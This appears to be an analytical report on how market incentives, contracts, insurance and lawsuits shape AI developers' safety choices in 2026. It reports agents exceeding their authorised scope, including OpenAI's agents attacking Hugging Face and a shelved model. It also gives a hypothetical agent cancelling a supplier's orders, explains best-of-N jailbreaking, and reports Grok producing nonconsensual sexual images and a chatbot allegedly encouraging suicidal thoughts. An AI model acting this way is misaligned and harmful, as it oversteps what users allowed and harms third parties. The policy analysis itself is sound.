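Many companies' main worry about a Chinese model is that their data will end up in China. With an open-weight model, they can keep their data from the developer by running the model on their own computers or renting it from a US host. 一色 warns that a service such as OpenRouter may send requests for the same model to different hosts, so a customer needs to check who is running the model and where.

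Running a model locally has other advantages. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that it could let the US military keep sensitive information on its own systems, inspect and adapt the model, and avoid depending on one supplier. A hospital or a bank might want to run a model locally for the same reasons. Open-weight models can also help defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used them in July 2026 to respond to an attack by OpenAI's agents.

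But moving a model to another server doesn't change how it responds. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own equipment, so the weaknesses it found would also exist in a company's private copy. The company can reduce the danger by limiting the agent's permissions, filtering what it reads, or training the model further. All of this costs money, so a small firm that chose the model to save money may do little of it.

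Even a well-informed firm may decide that the risk is worth taking. Suppose a US model costs $1 million a year and a Chinese one costs $200,000, and the firm expects one successful hijacking every ten years with the US model and 12 times as many, or 1.2 a year, with the Chinese one. The Chinese model saves the firm $800,000 a year and causes 1.1 more incidents a year. Regardless of the losses to anyone else, the firm is better off with the Chinese model if its own losses from an average incident are less than about $727,000.

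And a firm that runs its own copy safely doesn't stop other people from using theirs for attacks. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that today's Chinese models probably aren't capable enough to do much damage, but that later ones could be and that a ban would be futile. The first point is reassuring only for a while, because the UK institute estimates that open models are just four to seven months behind closed ones.

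### Copying by distillation and refusing to sell

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. When a competitor does this without permission, it gets some of the benefit of the original developer's research without paying for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have said that they detected Chinese companies doing this and are trying to stop it. The White House announced an initiative against the practice in April 2026.

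Here commercial and national interests largely coincide, because the developer wants to protect its sales and the government wants to preserve the US lead. Gertz and Kilcrease add that if competitors can copy each new model cheaply, the leading companies will have less reason to invest in the next. So a developer has good reason to look for suspicious accounts even if no customer asks. But companies like Lindy and Coinbase benefit from the cheap models that distillation may help produce.

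Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on distillation. The White House claimed that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but some experts doubted this. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation but far from all of it, since Kimi K3 is also the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. US developers have an interest in attributing a rival's success to copying. If the Chinese companies' own work matters more, stopping distillation will help the US lead less than those developers suggest.

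Whether commercial and security interests align is harder to judge when a developer refuses to sell. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, giving up paying customers it had an immediate commercial incentive to keep. The decision may still protect its business in the longer run by making its models harder to distill. Its value to national security depends on what the rejected customers do next. A company that wants Claude to write routine code can switch to Kimi or DeepSeek, and its payments then help fund a Chinese developer.

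Restrictions at home can have the same effect. In June 2026, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, and aicentral claims that US firms' use of Chinese models surged during that time. Chinese models had already held more than 30 percent of OpenRouter's traffic since February, so the suspension didn't start the shift to Chinese models, though it may have added to it.

### Consumers who want fewer safeguards

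In the consumer market, some people choose a product because it lacks a safeguard. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has promoted features such as its "spicy mode", which produces more vulgar material. According to CyberScoop, Grok generated millions of sexualised images of real people without their consent, including child sexual abuse material. That is strong evidence of use, but it doesn't show how many users paid or how many other people avoided Grok as a result.

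The pictures harmed the people in them rather than the customers, so demand gave xAI little reason to stop. The pressure came from governments. Regulators in the United States and abroad opened investigations, and several countries threatened to ban or restrict Grok and Musk's social network X. The AI researcher Emily Barnes thinks a company in the United States can offer such a feature without facing consistent legal consequences.

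Michael Daniel, a White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, argues that light regulation could cost US companies sales in places with higher standards, such as Europe. The threats against Grok give his argument some support, but they show only that a foreign government may keep an unsafe product out of its market, not that consumers there would refuse to use it.

In contrast, OpenAI reportedly put its planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Gertz and Kilcrease note that pornography was lucrative in the early days of home video and the internet, so OpenAI may have passed up a good deal of revenue. But an adult product might also have deterred advertisers or business customers, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. Erotica written for a consenting adult also isn't comparable to a fake nude picture of a real person,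 because its main dangers are to the user or to a child who gets past the age check.

### Whether consumers stayed with Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 gave consumers a chance to reward a company for keeping its safeguards, and some cancelled ChatGPT and installed Claude. Switching was easy, at least for users of the free versions. But people can install Claude and keep using ChatGPT, so a rise in installations can overstate how many switched.

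Later figures suggest that any lasting movement was small compared with ChatGPT's user base. In Zou's June survey, many more people still used ChatGPT as their main assistant than used Claude. InfoCom put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in May, and the subscriber figures that PYMNTS published in November imply nearly 1.2 billion. A million people could have switched permanently to Claude without visibly changing ChatGPT's total, though they would have noticeably enlarged Claude's much smaller consumer business.

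Anthropic also overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in April, soon after the dispute. Anthropic's share had already been rising for a year, so the dispute may not explain the change. Engineers who started using Claude Code that month may have admired the company's stand, or they may just have wanted help with programming.

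## What safety costs developers and when they pay it

Some safeguards use computing power that a developer could have sold. Others annoy customers, delay a launch or keep a model off the market. A developer may adopt them on principle, but it may also want to avoid lawsuits, satisfy a regulator or save scarce chips. Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions in 2026 help to distinguish some of these motives.

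### Computing power, refusals and delay

Gertz and Kilcrease point out that safeguards need continual investment as models become more capable. Part of the expense is inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model. For example, a developer may use a smaller model to check every request and answer for signs of a cyberattack.

If a developer spends 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on inference, and safeguards use a tenth of that computing, the safeguards cost 4 cents per dollar of revenue. That matters to a company with thin profits. The results in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) suggest that Anthropic made an operating profit of about 8 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about 3 cents in the third.

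The true cost of safeguards depends on what else the developer could use the chips for. If customers are waiting for capacity, the developer in this example could serve 11 percent more requests by switching its safeguards off. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the safeguards cost almost nothing, because the developer has already paid for the capacity. Anthropic could face either situation. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warns investors it may not get enough computing power.

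A safeguard can also lose a developer business when it interferes with legitimate requests. Sureka's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5* describes how Fable 5 passes high-risk prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that it outperforms by more than 10 percent on some important tests. The customer still gets an answer, so this probably loses Anthropic less business than a refusal would. A company that drafts reports with Fable 5 may never notice the switch, but a security firm testing a client's defences may often get the older model's answers, because it asks for much the same help as an attacker does.

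Delaying a launch can cost a developer more than the computing that safety work requires. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month for the six months until its successor arrives. If a month of safety testing postpones the model's launch but not its successor's, the developer loses $1 billion, a sixth of the extra revenue.

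Releasing a model too early can also be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". If a withdrawal would cost $10 billion, the month of testing is worthwhile for the developer when it reduces the chance of a withdrawal by more than 10 percentage points. Preventing harm to outsiders could justify the testing even when the reduction is much smaller, but that benefit wouldn't appear in the developer's accounts.

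Developers also choose which safety research to pay for. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Research on learning from human feedback had an obvious commercial reward, since it makes models better at doing what users want. The companies had published little or nothing in three other fields: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, preventing harm when several AI systems interact, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Delaney and his colleagues didn't expect the companies' incentives to work on these fields to improve much.

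Published papers are an imperfect measure, because a company may keep useful safety work secret. Incentives can also change. Developers have more reason to study how agents interact than they had in 2024, because companies now sell agents that work together.

### Thirty days of customers' data

The best-documented case of a safeguard that customers disliked is Anthropic's rule that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 with the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and applied to both. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, and is on general sale.

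According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing it. Many banks, law firms and hospitals want this arrangement because they handle other people's confidential information. The rule made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

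Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If each version had a 1 percent chance of working, 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A filter that checks one request at a time can't detect that they all came from the same person. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as larger examples.

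Anthropic let its staff read a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged it. A log that reviewers couldn't alter recorded every access. The company also promised not to train models on the data.

Customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports customers saying that a firm must notify its own customers and revise contracts when it lets a new supplier hold its data, and that many firms are also bound by rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on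 Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

These customers were protecting their own clients' data, and Anthropic says they generally understood why it wanted to keep the records. They could also benefit from the monitoring, since some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved passwords and other credentials stolen from enterprise customers. But much of the benefit would go to strangers whom an attacker might otherwise have harmed, while the customers bore the legal and administrative burden.

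Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing by 145 percent in the second. The commentator thezvi thinks the rule contributed to the slowdown, and notes that the company discusses the problem in its prospectus. He also mentions that users disliked several Opus models, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and that demand may dip in the summer. Government export restrictions also interrupted sales of Fable.

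If revenue had grown by 145 percent again, it would have reached about $28 billion instead of $17 billion. One data rule can't plausibly explain an $11 billion gap. Some customers who avoided Fable probably bought Opus from Anthropic instead, because the rule didn't apply to the newest Opus model. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing customers who had zero-retention agreements with similar customers who didn't, before and after June.

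Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...". Metz quotes this passage in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* and adds that Anthropic saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar policy.

In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that would monitor its most advanced models for misuse without retaining customers' prompts. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic began rolling out an early version on 23 November.

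| Arrangement | Where the records stay | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Nowhere | Nobody, once the system has discarded it |
| June rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | The customer's staff |

Under the new system, Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can see the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the system and expects the storage fees to be insignificant.

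The 30-day requirement survives, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is only partly right to call this a reversal. The requirement did lapse for some customers for a while. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that eligible organisations may use Fable with zero retention in their own internal applications until the new system is ready for them. Anthropic had said that it couldn't detect the most sophisticated misuse without storing data, but it then let these customers go without storage for months. Its filters for individual requests still applied, and it presumably chose customers it considered unlikely to misuse the model.

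The new system may detect less misuse than the original rule would have. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to provide staff to handle the alerts. A bank with a large security team may investigate a stolen password faster than Anthropic could. A small company may leave the alert unread, and one whose managers are misusing the model would not want to investigate. An attacker who spreads the work across several customers' accounts could also be harder to catch if no one can compare the records.

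Still, the episode is an encouraging example of what companies can achieve when safety and sales conflict. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic spent hundreds of hours working on an alternative with more than 100 customers. The alternative keeps much of the monitoring while burdening customers far less. Customer complaints and a competitor's offer gave Anthropic a reason to reduce that burden, but not to strengthen the safeguard.

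### Models withheld, restricted or shelved

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, citing the danger of misuse. The public couldn't buy a model of that class until Fable 5 appeared on 9 June. It's hard to estimate the sales Anthropic gave up, but the company evidently kept growing, since its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to offer a large new model to everyone while demand was rising so fast. That could explain the two-month delay, but not why Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 have remained available only to approved partners while anyone can buy the matching versions of Fable. Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, so running either for another customer should take about as much computing power, and a chip shortage would be a reason to restrict both. Restricting only Mythos, which has fewer safeguards,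 makes sense if Anthropic is worried about how people would use it.

A company can worry about misuse for commercial reasons. Anthropic warns investors that it would suffer if its safeguards failed and criminals used its models to do damage. It also has reason to fear the government. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that export restrictions led the company to disable both models for all customers in June. At least for now, these motives would lead to the same decision as concern for the public. But a company that restricts a model mainly because it fears regulators may stop restricting it when they lose interest.

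OpenAI made a similar division within a single product when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but reserved the model's full cyber capabilities, which it had rated as critical, for a small group of testers. Most customers don't need those capabilities, so OpenAI could still sell them nearly everything they wanted. If 2 percent of customers needed the restricted functions and half of those got approval, only 1 percent would have a reason to leave. But the security firms in that group might pay unusually well, so more than 1 percent of revenue could be at risk.

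OpenAI made a more drastic decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, the Wall Street Journal reported in September. Customers have their own reasons to avoid this kind of misalignment, so releasing the model could have driven them away. It could also have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and new regulation, which the company had particular reason to fear after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

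OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a different model in the same generation, so customers could still buy a new model. It lost only the extra revenue Astra would have brought in, perhaps for a few months, since thezvi expects a version 6.2 of both models. Shelving Astra also left more computing power for other work. That could have made the decision easier, although a chip shortage wouldn't explain why OpenAI cancelled a launch it had already planned.

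### The promise to pause

Anthropic and OpenAI had other models to sell in each of these cases. A pause in development would be a harder test, because it could let competitors overtake the company that paused. Anthropic once promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but it removed that promise from its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

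A developer that pauses alone may give up revenue without making anyone safer. Suppose two developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year. If one pauses and the other continues as before, the chance of a disaster falls from about 2 percent to 1 percent. But if the paused developer's customers move to the competitor and this doubles the competitor's risk, the chance returns to 2 percent.

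The argument is weaker if the risk comes mainly from what a model can do, because doubling the number of customers wouldn't double it. A pause by the developer with the most dangerous model would be valuable even if its customers left. Under the new condition, Anthropic would pause when its competitors were far behind and pausing would hurt it least, but might continue when they were close and the temptation to neglect safety was greatest.

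Dario Amodei made a stronger-sounding promise on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. It will let in outside evaluators without waiting for others, but it wants the rest of the plan to apply to the whole industry.

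New shareholders can't force Anthropic to break Amodei's promise, because the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. But outside shareholders also couldn't outvote the founders to make a reluctant chief executive slow down.

The company could afford to stop developing new models for a short time. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough on its own to cover the $69.8 billion of its commitments due within a year. It could also keep selling its existing models during the pause. A year-long pause would be much harder. Since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, customers would probably start leaving long before the year was over, while the company would still have to pay for computing power.

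### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published it on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. OpenAI has no comparable document yet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public this year "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027. So Anthropic's statements can't be checked against what its main competitor would tell investors under the same rules.

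In the prospectus, Anthropic presents safety partly as a reason to buy. The founders tell shareholders that they set up the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Amodei makes the commercial case, claiming that safety attracts enterprises. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he had already made this claim to Fortune.

A public reputation for safety may also bring in business customers. Anthropic tells investors that people who use Claude on their own go on to recommend it at work. If some of them chose Claude because they trusted the company, their employers could become customers without ever comparing safeguards. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for such sales, and people could just as easily recommend Claude because it writes good code.

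It also says its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers reward the safest developer. If the reward were large enough, competitors would have to adopt the same constraints or lose sales. Both can be true only if customers pay for some precautions and not for others.

Anthropic also warns that a serious incident involving any advanced AI, including another company's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Sellers of good used cars have a similar problem in Akerlof's model, because buyers judge every car by the average. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in making its competitors safer. Spending more on its own safeguards does little to achieve that, which may be one reason it prefers rules for the whole industry.

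These warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks the events are. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's is still unusually long, filling 28 percent of the prospectus, compared with no more than about 15 percent for SpaceX, which went public in June. But the extra pages might only mean that Anthropic's lawyers were more thorough or that its business is harder to explain.

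A prospectus is also meant to sell shares, which gives a company a reason to play down risks. In thezvi's view, Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Its admission that precautions could slow it down is more informative than its general warnings about catastrophe, because the admission concerns a specific disadvantage that could make investors pay less for the shares.

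Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and fell to about $87 within days. Many buyers may have dismissed the talk of catastrophe as legal caution. Buyers who took it seriously still had little financial reason to weigh the harm to others, because shareholders can lose no more than what they paid for the shares.

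## Who bears the loss under contracts, insurance and lawsuits

Company law limits what Anthropic's shareholders can lose, and Anthropic limits its own losses by contract. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits, revenue and data. As far as the law allows, these limits apply even when Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the damage. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer therefore bears almost the whole loss, as buyers do in Oi's account of risky products.

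OpenAI also limits what business customers can recover to 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary by a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas puts the effective limit for consumers at $100. Shops that supply OpenAI with product listings can recover at most $1,000 under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*.

Both developers make one large exception, an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. If someone claims that a model's output infringes their copyright, the developer will defend its business customer and pay any damages, without the 12-month limit. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Adobe were offering similar indemnities, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. These may be the unlimited promises that Moreira Tomei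 and colleagues had in mind. If so, the promises are much narrower than they sound, because they cover intellectual property but not cyberattacks or misbehaving agents.

Still, the copyright indemnity shows that customers can get developers to take on a loss that both sides understand. Companies could identify the risk, and the developer had chosen the training data. OpenAI also uses its indemnity to encourage caution, since its *Service terms* (2026) remove the protection from customers who disable or ignore the safety features it provides.

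For most other risks, developers assign duties to customers instead of making promises to them. Anthropic requires customers to decide whether an output suits its purpose and when a person should check it, and to warn their own users that factual statements in the output may be false. OpenAI makes customers responsible for supervising their agents and for everything the agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

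Application companies can offer their own customers similar terms. Linear, which makes project-management software, added an intellectual property indemnity in 2026 and applied its liability limits to both sides, according to its *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026).

### When an agent damages a third party

Suppose a wholesaler orders stock with an AI agent from a small application company, which built the agent on another company's model. To free up goods for the wholesaler, the agent enters a supplier's ordering system and cancels other customers' orders, which costs the supplier $2 million. The wholesaler pays the application company $60,000 a year. The application company pays the model provider $300,000 a year for the model use of all its customers. Both contracts limit liability to 12 months' fees.

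| Claim | What limits it | Most that the claimant recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against wholesaler | The wholesaler's assets | $2 million |
| Wholesaler against its insurer | An AI exclusion | Nothing |
| Wholesaler against application company | 12 months' fees | $60,000 |
| Application company against model provider | Its own $60,000 loss, and a model sold without a warranty | $60,000, and probably nothing |

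The contracts leave the wholesaler, which chose the agent, with at least $1.94 million of the loss, while the model provider pays no more than 3 percent. This isn't necessarily bad for safety, because the wholesaler has a strong reason to look for a better-behaved agent, and the provider may lose business as a result. But that incentive improves safety only if the wholesaler can tell which agents behave well, and the provider knows far more about the model than the wholesaler does.

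The supplier never agreed to any of these limits, so it can also sue the model provider directly, and would probably want to if the wholesaler went bankrupt. Its chances would be uncertain, because American courts often refuse damages for negligence or a defective product when the loss is purely financial, and the provider could blame the wholesaler's poor supervision. The supplier would have a better case if it had suffered physical damage, such as a warehouse fire.

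Even if the supplier won, the provider might be able to pass the bill on. In May 2025 OpenAI published an agreement that made customers cover its losses from claims related to their own applications, with no 12-month limit. Under it, the small application company could have owed the full $2 million for the behaviour of a model it couldn't inspect. OpenAI replaced the agreement in January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). Anthropic's indemnity from its customers is narrower, covering claims related to a customer's inputs or to forbidden uses, but lawyers could argue over whether an agent's decision is "related to" the prompt that started it.

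Other customers might never learn who won that argument, since Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private. The provider would have to bear the loss anyway if the small company couldn't pay, or if the customer were a ransomware gang.

### What insurers will cover

The wholesaler's insurer paid nothing in this example, but a real one might pay. Many existing cyber and general liability policies already cover some AI risks, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Insurers call this cover "silent AI" when a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is silent. An insurer can hardly charge less for safer AI if it doesn't know that its policies cover AI.

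Insurers are trying to limit this exposure. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The filings don't show how many policies contain an exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far.

Whether an insurer pays for an AI accident can depend on how an exclusion is worded. Suppose an employee follows a mistaken AI-written email and leaves a heater on, and the warehouse burns down. An insurer that excludes claims "for" AI-generated output might still pay, while one that excludes claims "arising out of" it might not. Older exclusions for data loss or professional services could also apply, even though insurers wrote them for other risks.

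Start-ups and a few specialist insurers sell policies designed for AI. An article for LawAI, a legal research institute, lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the article's author. In 2025 Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. It might apply if a customer service chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent and the company using it was sued. AIUC links its cover to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes independent audits and repeated testing.

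A company that buys AI insurance may still be uninsured for some losses. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so a company that upgrades its model mid-year could lose its cover. This is a serious restriction because developers replace their best models every few months. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Applied strictly, this exclusion would rule out all large language models, since even their developers can't fully explain them.

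### Whether insurers can make AI safer

In theory, an insurer has a reason to do the checking that customers can't. It loses money on careless companies, so it will charge them more, demand better precautions or refuse to cover them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property in areas prone to natural disasters, where owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates after insurers raised their prices. If AI insurers could do the same, companies would also have a reason to protect third parties, at least where the law makes them pay for those parties' losses.

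The history of cyber insurance is less encouraging. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. It hoped insurers would use their claims data to find the most effective protections and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to improve security. Insurers lacked good data because companies didn't report many attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry.

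Insurers also struggled to check what their customers were doing. Most relied on long questionnaires, which can't show whether a company has set up its encryption properly. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers now base their prices mainly on a company's revenue and industry.

Pricing insurance by company size can discourage spending on safety. Suppose better monitoring would cost a company $30,000 a year and reduce its expected claims by $50,000. An insurer that could verify the monitoring could cut the premium by up to $50,000, and the company would gain from any cut above $30,000. If the insurer charges every company of that size the same premium, the company spends $30,000 and the insurer keeps the $50,000 saving.

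Both sides can point to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff observe that a company may adopt it but forget to turn it on for some old accounts. These points are compatible because insurers can spread a simple precaution that nearly everyone recommends, even if they do a poor job of checking how companies use it.

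Some precautions for AI agents are equally simple, such as limiting what an agent can access or having a person approve large payments. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 97 percent of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked access controls for it. Such controls look like an obvious requirement for insurers to impose, though the figure would mean more alongside the share of other companies that lacked them. There is no similarly simple test for whether a model will pursue the wrong objective. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers often can't see which models a company uses or whether it has the controls it claims.

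The start-ups may do better than cyber insurers did, because some of them specialise in testing AI. But they are competing in a fast-growing market, where an insurer that demands expensive tests may lose customers to one that sends a questionnaire. AIUC's employee, who has an interest in the market's success, acknowledges that verification could turn into box-ticking. The security expert Adam Shostack predicts in *AI Insurance Won't Save You* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that no customer will ever receive a payout. That seems too pessimistic, since an insurer that never paid would have trouble keeping its customers.

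Heavy dependence on a few models can also expose insurers to many claims at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a claim, can expect about ten claims a year if their accidents are unrelated. If they all use the same model and share its faults, the insurer might have no claims for 99 years and 1,000 in the next. The average is the same, but the insurer could go bankrupt. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds would provide more money for claims, but their terms would have to define an AI disaster precisely enough to determine when they pay out.

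### Developers that cannot buy enough cover

Anthropic told investors that its insurance may not be enough for the claims its models could cause, and that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes this warning and adds that Anthropic may be unable to get cover for some AI risks at a reasonable price. OpenAI seems to have had the same difficulty, which suggests that this is more than a general prospectus warning.

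*OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, published by The Decoder, cites the Financial Times' unnamed sources as saying that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, in one copyright settlement. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, or setting aside its own money for claims, and Anthropic was already using some of its own funds for the settlement.

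The insurers' retreat matters most for small companies and the people they harm. A rich developer that can't buy insurance has a stronger incentive to be careful, because it pays all damages itself. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments exceed the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina, though it needs much of that money for computing. But an application company with $500,000 in the bank can't set aside enough to compensate the supplier in the earlier example, so the supplier may get very little.

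### The chatbot lawsuits

A developer's wealth gives it a reason to be careful only if victims have some chance of winning in court or getting a settlement. The best-known cases so far concern harm to young users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She claimed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the company had designed the app defectively, been negligent and failed to warn of the dangers. She also sued Google, which she said had contributed to the technology.

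In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the maker of a component. A model developer may therefore be liable for an application that another company sells, regardless of any agreement between the two companies.

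The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several similar ones, and did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and the judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o, the model he used. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew that April, so the case concerns an earlier version of the model.

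OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use. Its consumer terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. The argument is less persuasive because OpenAI had not checked its users' ages.

Both companies changed their products after the lawsuits. Character Technologies introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. A month after the Raines sued, OpenAI launched parental controls, including alerts when a teenager appears to be in acute distress. The lawsuits probably contributed, but they weren't the only pressure. Character Technologies mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban.

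Most of these cases involve a customer, or the customer's family, suing the company that made the product. People with no connection to the product have a harder case to make. *Who Pays When It Breaks* (reddogsecurity) describes a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026. A former beneficiary had used ChatGPT to draft 44 legal motions containing invented precedents, and Nippon Life says it spent about $300,000 responding to them. It is claiming $10.3 million. If Nippon Life wins, OpenAI will have to pay for a customer's misuse of ChatGPT, even though that customer may have been satisfied with the product.

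A developer's warnings to its users can weaken a legal claim by someone who isn't a user. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host, over a false accusation of embezzlement that ChatGPT had generated. The court ruled against him partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the accusation hadn't believed it. The warnings that Anthropic requires its customers to give may therefore protect Anthropic as well as the people who read them.

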